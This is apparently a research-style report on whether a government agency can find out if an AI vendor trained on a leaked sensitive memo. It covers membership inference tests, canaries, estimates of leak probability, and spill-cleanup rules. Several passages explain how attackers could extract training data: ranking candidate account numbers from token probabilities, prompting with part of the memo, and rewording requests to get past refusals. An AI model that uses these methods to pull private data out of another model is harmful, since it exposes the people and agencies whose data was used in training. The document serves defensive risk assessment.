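An agency usually can't find out by testing the model. If a text appears only once in the training data, even the best tests miss it most of the time, and nobody outside the vendor can reliably estimate how often a positive result is wrong. The vendor's records are much better evidence, if the agency can get them.

A model can train on a text and never reproduce it, so failing to extract the memo doesn't show that it wasn't used. The agency would need membership inference, which looks for subtler signs that the model trained on it.

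### From the loss to the likelihood ratio

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) studied how to tell whether a record was in a model's training data, using classification models from commercial services, including Google's and Amazon's. They trained a second model to distinguish the target model's outputs on its training records from its outputs on other records.

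The simplest test for a language model is to compute its average loss per token on the memo. An unusually low loss counts as a positive result. But a memo full of standard clauses could test positive even if nobody uploaded it, and an oddly written one could test negative even if the model was trained on it. Most later tests are designed to correct for these errors.

| Test | What it compares | What the tester needs |
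|---|---|---|
| Loss | The text's average loss with a fixed threshold | Token probabilities |
| Compression | The loss with how small a file compressor can make the text | Token probabilities |
| Min-K% | The loss on only the least likely tokens, such as the bottom fifth, with a threshold | Token probabilities |
| Neighborhood | The loss on the text with the loss on slightly altered versions | Token probabilities for every version |
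| Reference model | The loss under the target model with the loss under a similar model that never saw the text | Token probabilities from both models |
| Likelihood ratio | The loss with the losses of many models trained with and without the text | Token probabilities and many specially trained models |
| Output-only | The model's attempts to complete or recognize the text, or how much its answers vary | Ordinary answers |

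All but the last are typically out of reach for ordinary chatbot users, who can't see the token probabilities of the memo's own words.

The likelihood-ratio test comes from Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. The tester trains some models on data that include the text $x$ and others on data that don't, records the loss on $x$ in both groups, and fits a bell curve to each. If the target model's loss is $\ell$, the test computes

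$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\ell \mid \text{trained with } x)}{p(\ell \mid \text{trained without } x)}$$

Suppose that models trained without the memo have an average loss of 2.14 on it, models trained with it have an average of 2.12, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.02. If the vendor's model has a loss of 2.11, that is 1.5 standard deviations below the first average and 0.5 below the second. The likelihood ratio is then $e^{(1.5^2 - 0.5^2)/2}$, or about 2.7. If the agency previously thought there was a 1 percent chance that the vendor trained on the memo, it should now raise that estimate to about 2.7 percent.

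This comparison works equally well for easy and difficult texts because each text has its own baseline. But no agency can train dozens of copies of a commercial model.

### Why false alarms matter more than average accuracy

The *true-positive rate* is the share of texts from the training data that a test flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of other texts that it flags by mistake. A stricter threshold for flagging lowers both rates.

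A test can have above-chance average accuracy and still give unreliable positive results. Carlini and colleagues applied the loss test to an image classifier, and it was right 60 percent of the time on an even mix of used and unused images. But among the 1 percent of images with the lowest loss, which should be the surest cases of training, it was right only 48 percent of the time. The test was good at recognizing images that the model had not trained on. An agency that wants to confront a vendor needs positive results it can trust, so the useful figure is the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate.

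Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if training on the text was unlikely to begin with. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a vendor trained on a given memo, and a test has a true-positive rate of 5 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. Out of 100,000 such memos, the vendor trained on 1,000, and the test flags 50 of them. It also flags 99 of the other 99,000. A positive result is therefore right in 50 cases out of 149, or about 34 percent of the time. In general, with a prior probability $\pi$,

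$$P(\text{used} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

A negative result lowers the probability that the document was used from 1 percent to about 0.95 percent, so the agency learns almost nothing from it. If the false-positive rate were 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent, only about 5 percent of positive results would be correct.

The agency's estimate, before testing, of the chance that its document was used matters just as much. If the officer had switched off training and the agency puts that chance at one in 10,000, a positive result from the original test is right about 0.5 percent of the time. Finding out whether the account allowed training may therefore be more useful than running the test.

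### How well the tests work

Researchers often summarize a test by its *AUC*, the ranking score reported for the Hubble experiments, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues tried five tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights. Except on computer code, no test scored above 0.6. The models had gone through their huge training dataset only about once, and many unused texts overlapped with used ones. On average, 39 percent of the seven-word sequences in unused scientific papers also appeared in the training data. Official memos share boilerplate, so they probably have the same problem.

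Some earlier tests had seemed much better, but Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* that eight published test sets were flawed. One compared Wikipedia texts from before 2017, which the models had trained on, with texts from after 2023, which they had not. At a 5 percent false-positive rate, the best published test caught 43 percent of the texts used in training. A simple word-counting program that never consulted a model caught 95 percent, and a program that only looked for dates caught 52 percent. The published test may also have been detecting the age of the texts. An agency could easily repeat the mistake by comparing an uploaded memo with newer memos or with memos from another office.

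These results left open whether better tests would succeed. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models, the largest with about a billion weights, to run the likelihood-ratio test properly. With a typical amount of data and a single pass over it, the AUC always stayed below 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.55. The test was more accurate when a model saw the data twice. In a model with 44 million weights, the AUC was 0.62 after one pass over a dataset and 0.74 after two passes over half of it.

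Hayes and colleagues also found that a text can test positive and still be very hard to extract. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores in one model, 713 were training texts, but an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90 percent chance of extracting even the easiest of them. A positive result for the memo would therefore not mean that a stranger could extract it.

The benchmarks of 2026 confirm that tests without a close reference model are weak. In *CheckMIABench* (2026), no test scored significantly above chance on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 tests on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, and the best averaged 0.68, mostly because of high scores on collections of math exercises. The average was about 0.60 on real users' chats from the fine-tuning data, the closest material to the memo, and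 0.50 on chats in the data on preferred answers. An ordinary chatbot user could run only the tests that rely on the model's answers alone, and these scored between 0.47 and 0.52. Scores rose with model size up to 13 billion weights and hardly at all after that.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative experiment for the memo, in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a late, 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's training with new documents inserted. To choose the documents, they matched candidates in pairs by source, length and difficulty, then flipped a coin to decide which of each pair to insert. The developer's released model had trained on the same data in the same order without the inserted documents, so it was a nearly perfect reference.

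Training on a document once made its tokens about 2 percent more likely on average. In 85 percent of 4,832 pairs, the inserted document gained more than its partner. But documents varied so much that the gain was rarely enough to identify any one of them. With the perfect reference and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the basic comparison caught 3.8 percent of the inserted documents, and a version that adjusts for each document's noise caught 8.8 percent. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the better version caught 2.9 percent. The 5 percent in the example above was therefore high for a text that a model has seen once.

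Short, formulaic texts were easier to identify. With a separate threshold for each type of document, the basic comparison detected 52 percent of posts from question-and-answer sites but only 5.5 percent of scientific papers. A memo is formulaic but fairly long, so it is hard to say how easily it would be detected. Repetition raised the detection rate for scientific papers from 6 percent with one copy to 14 percent with two, 41 percent with four and 79 percent with eight, though each figure for repeated papers comes from only about 100 pairs. After later training to turn the model into a chatbot, 89 percent of the average effect remained.

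A set of documents is much easier to test than a single one. Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting training on the set, at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. They needed 87 when the reference was an earlier public version of the model, a more realistic option for an outsider. An agency whose staff uploaded dozens of similar reports could benefit from this, provided it has comparable reports that nobody uploaded. A poorly matched comparison can produce a false positive. When the researchers compared 13 scientific papers they had not inserted with posts from question-and-answer sites, the test wrongly indicated in more than 99.9 percent of trials that the model had trained on the papers. The model had trained on other scientific papers, which made these more predictable too.

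The tester also needs the text in the form the vendor used. The effect of training on a paper's source code was only about a third as large when measured on text from the PDF. If the officer pasted an early draft, a test using the final memo could miss evidence that the model was trained on the draft.

Fine-tuning can leave a much stronger signal. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) compared a fine-tuned model with its original version on the tokens that the fine-tuned model still predicted wrongly. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, they identified 66 percent of the fine-tuning texts at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, and 14 percent when that rate was held to 0.1 percent. If 1 percent of the documents tested had been used in fine-tuning, a positive result at the stricter setting would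 be right about 59 percent of the time. However, the method needs token probabilities from both versions of the model, and each chat probably leaves a weaker trace when a vendor fine-tunes on millions of them.

### Why a positive result is not proof

All these false-positive rates come from experiments in which the researchers knew the training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024), the central argument is that nobody can measure the rate for a commercial model. For the memo $x$, a test statistic $T$ and the set $S$ of results that count as positive, the rate is

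$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D \setminus \{x\})}\big[T(f,x) \in S\big]$$

The test's false positive rate is the chance that a model trained on the vendor's dataset without the memo would still test positive. To estimate it, the agency would have to train many such models at enormous cost, without knowing the vendor's dataset or training method.

Zhang and colleagues reject three common substitutes. The first is to use texts written after the model's training, but these differ in date and topic. The second is to choose texts from just before and just after the training cutoff. This reduces the problem, but vendors' stated cutoffs aren't always accurate, and the method can't test older documents. The third is to compare a published text with its unpublished drafts, but other texts in the training data can repeat details from the published version. If J. K. Rowling had picked Harry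 Potter's name at random from a list, a model that never trained on the books would still give "Harry Potter" a higher probability than another name on the list, such as "Leo Osborne", because many web pages mention Harry Potter.

This last objection is weaker for an unpublished memo, but it still applies because the government might later publish a contract notice that names the same supplier and price. A similar document in the training data could also cause a false alarm by itself. Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that tests often flag unused samples that closely resemble training samples, and warned that a company could use this to discredit an auditor in court.

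The matched-control method that Cooper and colleagues propose for extraction guarantees a false-positive rate only under certain conditions. To claim a rate of 0.1 percent, the agency would need at least 999 memos that the model never trained on. The guarantee also applies to a memo drawn in the same way as those controls, but the agency chose its memo because someone uploaded it. The method still seems good enough for an internal damage assessment if the memos are truly similar. The result would be easier to challenge if the agency used it as proof against a vendor, as Zhang and colleagues argue convincingly.

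They accept three kinds of evidence as sound. One is extraction of a long, unpredictable passage with a prompt that doesn't reveal the passage. Another is a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. In the studies they cite, the watermark was detected when at least about 5 percent of the training text carried it, and one memo could never make up that much of the text. The third is a canary that the owner picked at random.

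### Could agencies plant canaries?

A canary avoids the problem of retraining because the randomness comes from the person who plants it. Suppose an agency picks a code at random from a set $\mathcal{X}$ and puts it in a document. It later ranks that code against all the others it could have picked, as in measuring exposure. If the model's training was independent of the choice, the real code is no more likely than any other to rank near the top, so

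$$\Pr[\text{the real code ranks in the top } k] \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

If the agency counts a nine-digit code as positive when it ranks in the top million, the false-positive rate is at most 0.1 percent, whatever the vendor's dataset and training method. The agency can estimate the rank by scoring a random sample of codes instead of all of them.

The memo's account number might already work as a canary, but only if it is random and appears in no other text that the vendor could have used. Real account numbers may follow a pattern, and if this one also appears in a payment record, a positive result might only show that the model had trained on that record.

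A canary that appears only once in the training data will probably test negative, since a single copy in a huge corpus is unlikely to raise its rank even into the top thousandth. An agency could repeat one code in every document from an office to give the model more copies to learn from, but a positive result would then identify the office and not the document. Vendors' filters might also remove the code as a possible personal identifier.

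If agencies try this, a visible reference number looks more practical than hidden text. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding a canary in a web page's code, where crawlers collect it, but an officer who copies three paragraphs into a chatbot could easily leave it out. The officer could just as easily leave out a reference number that appears only on the first page, so the number would have to appear several times.

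Newer methods are designed to remain detectable after rewording. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) describes canaries that steer the topic of a text, and reports an AUC above 0.86 even after the whole document is paraphrased. That could help when a vendor trains on the chatbot's summary instead of the memo. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) describes a method that guarantees a limit on false positives and needs only ordinary access to the model, but it covers whole datasets and was tested on fine-tuning. An agency that produces standard reports in large numbers could plant such marks with little effort, but they can't help with a document that someone has already uploaded.

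### How a test can repeat the spill

Computing the memo's loss requires running the memo through the model, which for a commercial model normally means sending the full text to the vendor again. If the agency hasn't approved that service for CUI, the test is a second spill and creates a new stored copy. Running an output-only test in a consumer account with training switched on could also put the memo, and the multiple altered copies that some tests require, into a later model's training data.

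An agency can safely run the test on its own approved computers if the vendor publishes the model's weights, but vendors don't publish the weights of the leading commercial models. The agency could also use a version of the same model on a government system approved to hold the memo, if that version exposes token probabilities. Otherwise, the vendor could run the test on the copy of the memo it already has.

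An agency can test a planted canary by sending only the code and a few harmless words that precede it, without the rest of the document. It should still not reuse the code in later tests, because the vendor now has a new copy that could affect the results.

### What the vendor's records can show

The vendor can check directly whether it trained on the memo, without inferring it from tiny changes in probability. It can look for the chat in its logs, check whether the account's settings allowed training that day, and search its training datasets for the text. If it finds the memo in a dataset, its records of training runs should show which models used that dataset. The agency can identify the chat by account, date and time, so it doesn't have to send the memo again.

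Records can also support a negative answer, which the tests can't. If they show that the vendor deleted the chat before assembling any training data, or that the chat was never eligible for training, the agency has good reason to believe the weights contain no trace of it.

A search can miss a document that is in the training data, though. Searching by account won't find a chat that the vendor has unlinked from the user's account. Searching for the memo's exact text could miss a shortened or edited version. The vendor should also look for the chatbot's summary, which may have entered training separately. If the vendor says it found nothing, the agency should ask what it searched and whether that included backups of old datasets.

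The agency also has to trust the vendor's answer. A vendor that broke a contract by training on government data has a motive to search badly, and if the document was entered through a personal account, the agency may have no contractual right to a search. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes cryptographic proofs that tie a training run to approved data sources and rules, so that an outsider could check a vendor's statement without seeing the data. It treats watermarks as a supplement to these checks. But a vendor would have to build the proofs into the training process in advance, so they can't show whether an existing model was trained on a particular memo.

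## How likely is a leak overall?

A single upload of the contracting officer's memo is very unlikely to leak from a model's weights. The chance is about one in 18 million under middling assumptions and about one in 280 under pessimistic ones. The estimates differ so much because some of the probabilities behind them are little better than guesses. The copy on the vendor's servers is almost certainly the greater danger.

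These figures assume that the officer pasted the memo once into a personal account with training switched on, and didn't delete the chat. A leak means that someone outside the government and the vendor gets the correct account number, or a nearly exact copy of the distinctive paragraph, from a model trained on that chat. Five things have to happen. The vendor selects the chat for training (S), the sensitive text survives filtering (F), the model memorizes it (M), someone enters a suitable prompt (Q), and the text gets past refusals and output filters (O):

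$$P(\text{leak}) = P(S)\,P(F \mid S)\,P(M \mid S,F)\,P(Q \mid S,F,M)\,P(O \mid S,F,M,Q)$$

Each factor is the chance of one step given that the earlier ones have happened, because the steps are related. For example, a vendor that picks the memo for a small fine-tuning set also makes memorization more likely.

### The evidence for each factor

Whether a conversation is selected for training depends mostly on how much room the corpus has for chats. ChatGPT users produce more than a trillion tokens of conversation a day, so a ten-trillion-token corpus that was one-tenth chats would hold about 0.2 percent of a year's conversations. A 100-trillion-token corpus made up entirely of chats would hold about 20 percent. The message count is well established, but vendors don't publish the share of conversations they use. If the account's records show that training was off, the chance of selection drops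 to nearly zero, and so does the overall probability of a leak.

Any estimate of the chance that sensitive text gets past a vendor's filters is a guess, because nobody seems to have published how often those filters catch an account number in an official memo, let alone a sensitive paragraph.

The evidence is strongest for memorization, but deciding whether a text counts as memorized requires a cut-off. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) sets it at a probability of one in 100 per attempt for a four-token text and one in 10,000 for a 50-token text, though testers can adjust these limits to their tolerance for risk. At those limits, an attacker with the right prompt would need 100 attempts on average to get the account number and 10,000 to get a 50-token piece of the paragraph.

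Counting near-copies, OLMo 2 32B had at least a one-in-1,000 chance of producing 2.57 percent of Wikipedia passages, but Wikipedia text circulates in many copies. For a memo with one copy, 0.1 percent seems a reasonable middle value and may well be too high. Reaching 10 percent would take something like many uploads or several passes of fine-tuning. The experiments with planted texts support low values, at least for small models.

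The most useful evidence on prompting comes from *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, which compares harmless prompts with deliberate attacks on three open models. Everyday sentences led to a copied stretch of at least 50 tokens in 0.4 to 0.9 percent of outputs. Sentences resembling the training data did so in 1.4 to 2.8 percent, and the real openings of training documents in 9.0 to 13.6 percent. But even when given a document's real opening, the models continued that document correctly in only 1.0 to 2.2 percent of outputs. Most of the copied text came from other documents, so stumbling on one particular memo must be far rarer than stumbling on some training text. None of the three models had been turned into a chatbot, which could raise or lower these rates.

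The larger unknown is whether anyone with part of the memo will try to extract the rest from the model. The middle value of 1 percent is the product of an assumed 2 percent chance that such a person tries and an assumed 50 percent chance that the part they hold is useful. An agency can judge this better than any researcher, since it knows who received drafts or redacted copies.

Safeguards probably help least, because rewording a request got past some refusals, and because filters for published books would probably miss a memo.

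| Step | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor selects the chat | 0.1% | 1% | 20% | Rough calculation from chat volume |
| Text survives filtering | 30% | 70% | 95% | Guess |
| Model memorizes it | 0.001% | 0.1% | 10% | Good experiments, but on small models |
| Someone enters a suitable prompt | 0.1% | 1% | 20% | Mostly a guess |
| Text gets past safeguards | 50% | 80% | 95% | A few tests with published books |
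| **All five** | **1 in 670 billion** | **1 in 18 million** | **1 in 280** | Illustrative only |

The low and high cases are more extreme than any of the five guesses behind them, because each assumes that all five err in the same direction, but they are still not strict limits. Memorization adds more to the spread than any other step, since its high value is 10,000 times its low one. One good measurement of single-copy memorization in a very large model could therefore change the result a lot, while better data on output filters would hardly change it.

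An agency that needs a single number has to decide how likely the high case is. If it gives that case a 1 percent chance and the middle case 99 percent, the weighted average is about one in 28,000. Nearly all of that comes from the high case, so trying to rule it out, for instance by checking for repeated uploads, is a better use of the agency's time than refining the middle case.

### How the attacker changes the answer

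The agency may already know what kind of attacker to worry about, so the next table separates three kinds. The first three steps are the same for ordinary users and for an adversary who has part of the memo, and only the chance of a suitable prompt differs. For someone who has the model's weights, the table drops the last two steps and assumes memorization is five times as likely to be enough.

| Who is trying | Middle case | High case |
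|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users, none looking for the memo | 1 in 180 million | 1 in 5,500 |
| A persistent adversary who holds part of the memo | 1 in 360,000 | 1 in 60 |
| Someone with the weights and part of the memo | 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 11 |

The chance that at least one ordinary user enters a suitable prompt during the model's commercial life is 0.1 percent in the middle case and 1 percent in the high case. A user who came across the account number would probably not recognize it as real.

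An adversary who holds part of the memo knows what to ask for, and the table puts their chance of finding a suitable prompt at 50 percent in the middle case and 90 percent in the high case. NIST (2025), in a catalog of attacks on AI systems, gives the general rule that "the more the attacker knows, the more they can extract." It also warns that models can attribute personal details to the wrong person, so the adversary might extract a real account number and connect it to the wrong contractor.

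Someone who has the model's weights can avoid the vendor's filters and make unlimited attempts. They can also see every token's probability, which commercial services often withhold. According to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), OpenAI didn't provide these probabilities for GPT-5, nor did Anthropic's interface, while Google's provided them for Gemini's 20 most likely tokens.

An attacker who can see the model's full probabilities can rank every possible account number. Suppose the model reads nine digits as three groups of three. One run on the words that precede the number gives the probabilities of all 1,000 possible first groups. Another 1,000 runs cover the second group and a million cover the third, so about a million runs rank all billion numbers. Anyone able to run a large model could do this. The true number would only have to rank high enough for the attacker to find it by checking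 the leading candidates some other way.

The fivefold increase comes from *The Da Vinci Code*, where Cooper and colleagues found about five times as much memorized text as an attacker could extract word for word in 100,000 attempts per passage. It probably overstates what an attacker could recover, because they had the book to compare with. The table's figures are also for an attacker who already has the weights. For a closed model, that attacker would be a vendor employee or a thief, and the agency would have to multiply the figures by the chance of such a theft. A thief who gets that far into a vendor's network might also find the chat logs, which are much easier to read.

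### Many spills

A risk that is negligible for one memo may not be negligible for a whole government. If $N$ spills each have the same chance $p$ of leaking and are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

A total of 10,000 spills seems plausible for a large government, given that nearly 900 employees of one Victorian department visited ChatGPT within six months. With that many spills, the chance of at least one leak in the middle case is about 0.06 percent, and it would take about 12 million spills to raise it to 50 percent. In the high case, at least one leak is practically certain, and the expected number is 36.

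But spills aren't independent, since many go to the same few vendors. If one vendor fine-tunes heavily on chats and removes duplicates badly, every memo it receives is at higher risk. Suppose again that there is a 1 percent chance that the high case is true, but now for all 10,000 spills at once. The chance of at least one leak is then about 1.1 percent, compared with the 30 percent we get by putting the average of one in 28,000 into the formula, which assumes spills are independent. The expected number of leaks is about 0.36 either way, but with a shared cause a government would most likely see none, with a small chance of dozens.

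Attack methods can also cause leaks to cluster. The odd prompt that worked on ChatGPT in 2023 produced more than 10,000 different training passages, so a similar discovery could expose many agencies' texts within days. The formula also fails for repeated uploads. Each copy of a memo makes the model more likely to memorize the text, so twenty copies can't be treated as twenty separate chances at the same $p$.

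### Comparison with stored copies

There is no reliable figure for the chance that a stored chat leaks, but even a very small chance would match the risk from the model's weights. If a vendor stored a billion chats and a breach exposed 56 of them at random, each chat would have faced the same risk as the memo does from the weights in the middle case.

Known breaches have been far larger. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, list a February 2025 breach of the chatbot service OmniGPT that compromised more than 34 million messages. They also cite a flaw in Meta AI that let users see other people's private prompts, and more than 225,000 OpenAI login credentials that appeared on dark web markets. Someone with the officer's stolen password can open the chat history and read the whole memo without any skill in extraction.

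The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) ranked the dangers in much the same way as early as March 2023. In its *ChatGPT and large language models*, David C and Paul J worried less that models would learn automatically from queries than that the provider's staff or contractors would read stored queries, or that someone would hack, leak or, more likely, accidentally publish them. But they thought providers would "almost certainly" use the queries for development at some point.

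The two risks are closer in the high case, where the weights carry the same risk as a breach of 3.6 million chats out of a billion. The weights can also become the greater risk once the vendor has deleted every stored copy, because they may then be the only place where a trace of the memo remains.

### Is the risk small enough to ignore?

Mireshghallah and Li argue for treating the weights as a minor risk. They call verbatim leakage of pretraining data "overrated", especially for texts that appear fewer than four times. They also argue that researchers have the wrong priorities, since nearly half of the 1,322 privacy papers they analyzed concern leakage of training data. The experiments mostly support them for a memo that a vendor uses once in pretraining. But they regard memorization in fine-tuning as a real danger and note that fine-tuning often includes text from users, so their argument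 doesn't cover a vendor that fine-tunes on chats.

For routine documents, the expected loss also makes an expensive technical effort hard to justify. If a leak of the memo would do $10 million of damage, the expected loss is 56 cents in the middle case and about $360 at the average probability of one in 28,000. An agency would do better to spend the money on blocking uploads and getting stored copies deleted.

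The agency would probably never learn of a leak, so years without a reported one would be consistent with both the middle case and a much higher rate of unnoticed leaks.

Attacks may also improve while the weights stay the same. An attacker who obtains a copy of a model can keep it and try new methods as they appear, and some government information stays sensitive for decades. Better measurement has already raised the estimates for existing models. Larger models may also leak more. When Cooper and colleagues counted near-copies of passages from *The Great Gatsby*, they found 240 extractable passages in the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 and 4,324 in the 70-billion-weight version. Leading commercial models may be much larger still. The five-step estimate also leaves out paraphrases, so it understates the risk for a memo whose secret is a fact rather than a number.

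Multiplying a leak's harm by its probability also works badly as a guide when the harm is extreme. A one in 28,000 chance may be acceptable for a contractor's bank details but not for the name of an informant who could be killed. Treating the weights as a minor risk is reasonable for the contracting officer's memo, but it would be much harder to defend for highly classified material or for a document that dozens of employees uploaded.

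### What official bodies have said

The main security and standards agencies do not appear to have published a numerical estimate. In its 2024 list of generative AI risks, NIST described a situation fairly close to the memo's, warning that memorization may worsen privacy risks "even for data present only in a small number of training samples". It gave no probability, and noted that the sensitive information models had revealed under attack came from the public domain. The 2025 catalog reports that certain models revealed details such as e-mail addresses at a rate above 8 percent. But that figure follows a remark about information in the current conversation, so it may not concern training data at all, and it would be a mistake to use it as the chance of a leak from the weights.

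The US National Security Agency (NSA) has focused on other problems. Its *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK, covers three main risks: the data supply chain, maliciously altered data, and data that changes over time. It advises organizations to classify an AI system's output at the same level as its input, a rule that applies however unlikely a leak is. SC Media's *Leaky chatbots* mentions 2024 NSA guidance telling agencies to assume that public models may leak shared data, but doesn't name the document, so that claim is best treated as unconfirmed. The article also quotes the NSA's Neal Ziring, who warned in 2022 that attackers might query a model "in a mathematically guided fashion" to extract its training data. He was talking about models that agencies train themselves, often on far smaller and more sensitive datasets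 than a commercial chatbot's.

Under the European Data Protection Board's legal standard, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data, or of obtaining it through queries, is "insignificant" (EDPB, 2024). Regulators have to judge this case by case, considering all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. The risk to the memo would presumably meet that standard in the middle case, but probably not in the high case. But the standard covers the personal data of everyone in the training set, so a vendor could fail it even if this memo were safe.

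Australian rules show how much risk a government will accept. *Managing access to public generative AI tools* recommends letting federal staff use public tools for information classified up to OFFICIAL, the level for routine government business. Guidance from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2025) rules out all personal information and anything marked OFFICIAL: Sensitive or above. South Australia's Treasury warns in its *Guideline for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* that a provider may use submitted data to answer outsiders, and that hackers or the provider's employees or subcontractors may see it. The guideline doesn't rank these risks, but a ranking would make little difference to staff deciding what to paste, since keeping the text out of the chatbot prevents them all.

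## How do agencies contain and clean up a spill today?

US agencies follow a procedure designed for disks, file servers and e-mail. On an AI vendor's servers, it works only as far as the vendor cooperates. If the contracting officer pasted the memo into a consumer account, the agency can't complete the containment step because it can't isolate the vendor's systems. If the officer used a contracted government service, the agency can usually complete the whole procedure for the stored copies, but it can't complete the remediation step if the vendor has trained a model on the memo.

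The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which also issued the 2006 spillage policy, set the basic rules for classified information in its *National Instruction on Classified Information Spillage* (2008), known as CNSSI 1001. The instruction still seems to be in force, although it cites an executive order that Obama replaced in 2009. A December 2025 Defense Department inspection checklist, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Security Incident/Spillage* (2025), lists the instruction as a reference.

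CNSS may soon replace its spill instruction. In June 2026, the White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026) gave CNSS 90 days to review all its policies and instructions, and another 90 to rescind or harmonize those it selected. National Law Review (2026) puts the first deadline at 10 September, so the second falls around 9 December. CNSS does not appear to have announced what will happen to the spill instruction.

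The Defense Department has more detailed rules in DoD Manual 5200.01, Volume 3. The Department of the Air Force's *Information Security Program* (2022) reprints that manual word for word and adds the Air Force's own requirements. Control IR-9 in NIST's security catalog, SP 800-53, is much shorter but isn't limited to classified information. The memo is CUI, so the incident rules in the two military documents don't strictly apply to it, but they are still the best guide to what a full response involves.

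### From the first report to the damage assessment

Anyone who discovers a possible spill has to report it immediately. CNSS requires the agency to notify the owner of the information, the security manager, the manager responsible for the system's security and the incident response center. IR-9 adds that the warning should go through a channel the spill did not affect, so the officer should phone the security office rather than explain the problem in the same chat.

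Security staff then make a quick preliminary inquiry into whether protected information was lost or disclosed. If they find signs of a spill, they contain it by isolating the affected systems and blocking access, while preserving evidence and keeping essential work going. Speed matters because most backup systems run at night or in quiet periods, so a misplaced file can reach backup servers, tapes and off-site storage within a day, according to the Department of the Air Force's edition of the manual.

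The Committee on National Security Systems' policy treats all affected media as classified at the level of the spilled information until the agency completes its spill process. The policy also covers private systems, so a Secret document entered into a consumer chatbot would technically make part of the vendor's storage Secret, probably without the vendor knowing.

Once the agency has confirmed a spill, it opens a formal inquiry. The inquiry team includes security and IT managers, the information owner and, where appropriate, law enforcement. CNSS gives the team at least 15 questions to answer, from when the spill happened to whether further inquiry would make the damage worse. In the Defense Department, the inquiry should take no more than ten duty days, and nobody involved in the incident may lead it. The Air Force also requires the commander or director to appoint an inquiry official within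 three duty days of discovery. If signs of a crime or espionage emerge, the security inquiry stops until criminal or counterintelligence investigators have decided whether to take the case.

The agency then chooses a way to clean up, or *remediate*, the affected systems. When it knows the extent of the spill and exactly where the information is, it sends the owner a final report with measures to prevent a repeat. The owner and the agency head assess the risk to decide what else to do. If the inquiry finds a loss, disclosure or even a possible compromise, someone also has to determine the damage to national security.

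### The seven remediation options

CNSS lists seven options, roughly from mildest to most drastic. The table applies them to the vendor's copy of a chat and to a model trained on that chat.

| Option | Chat on the vendor's servers | Model trained on the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the information through the operating system | Easy, but backups and recoverable traces may remain | There is no separate file to delete |
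| Relabel the media at the right level and move them to a suitable environment | Impractical for a server shared with other customers | The vendor would have to withdraw the model from public use |
| Remove the information by approved technical means so that nobody can recover it | Possible if the vendor finds every copy | Depends on whether unlearning works |
| Erase the operating system, programs and all data files | Destroys other customers' data | Destroys that copy of the model |
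| Erase the partition tables and drive formats | Destroys other customers' data | Destroys that copy of the model |
| Erase and sanitize the media | Realistic mainly for drives the vendor is retiring | The vendor would have to do this to every copy of the model |
| Forfeit the media | The vendor gives up the drives | The vendor gives up every drive that holds the model |

The first and third options are realistic for a stored chat, but with a trained model, every option except the third either takes the model away from its users or doesn't work at all. CNSS says that an agency "may" use the listed procedures, so an agency could perhaps approve something else, such as having the vendor retrain the model without the memo.

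CNSS also names six factors that may decide the choice:

- the gap between the level of the information and the level the system is approved for
- what the information owner requires, given its sensitivity and the risk of disclosure
- the cost of new media and of the clean-up work
- the effect on operations
- existing agreements between the owner's organization and the organization that caused the spill
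- how well the chosen method works

For the memo, cost and sensitivity both favor deleting only the stored copies. No agency would ask a vendor to give up a server over a contractor's account number. The difference between levels matters more for classified material. Under the DoD manual, staff can overwrite and reuse media after a Secret spill, but after a Top Secret spill they must physically destroy the media or keep using them as Top Secret.

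If a spill happens in space the agency controls, CNSS lets the agency wait to sanitize the affected systems until they leave its control, unless the information owner decides otherwise. In the meantime, the agency has to isolate the spill and prevent unauthorized access. An agency that accidentally fine-tuned a model on the wrong documents, on its own computers, could therefore isolate the model, restrict access to it, and postpone the harder problem of cleaning it.

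That option isn't available for a consumer chatbot, because the agency never controlled the servers. CNSS requires less when a private or commercial system has no contractual requirement with the government. The agency head must still ensure that someone investigates, but the other steps apply only "to the extent practical", a phrase CNSS doesn't define.

### The memo in a consumer account

The first two steps can go well. The officer reports the mistake, opens the account and shows the security staff the chat, its date and its training setting. They should save all three on a system approved for CUI before anyone deletes the chat, because deleting it could destroy the best evidence of what left the agency. The Victorian child protection department never had such evidence.

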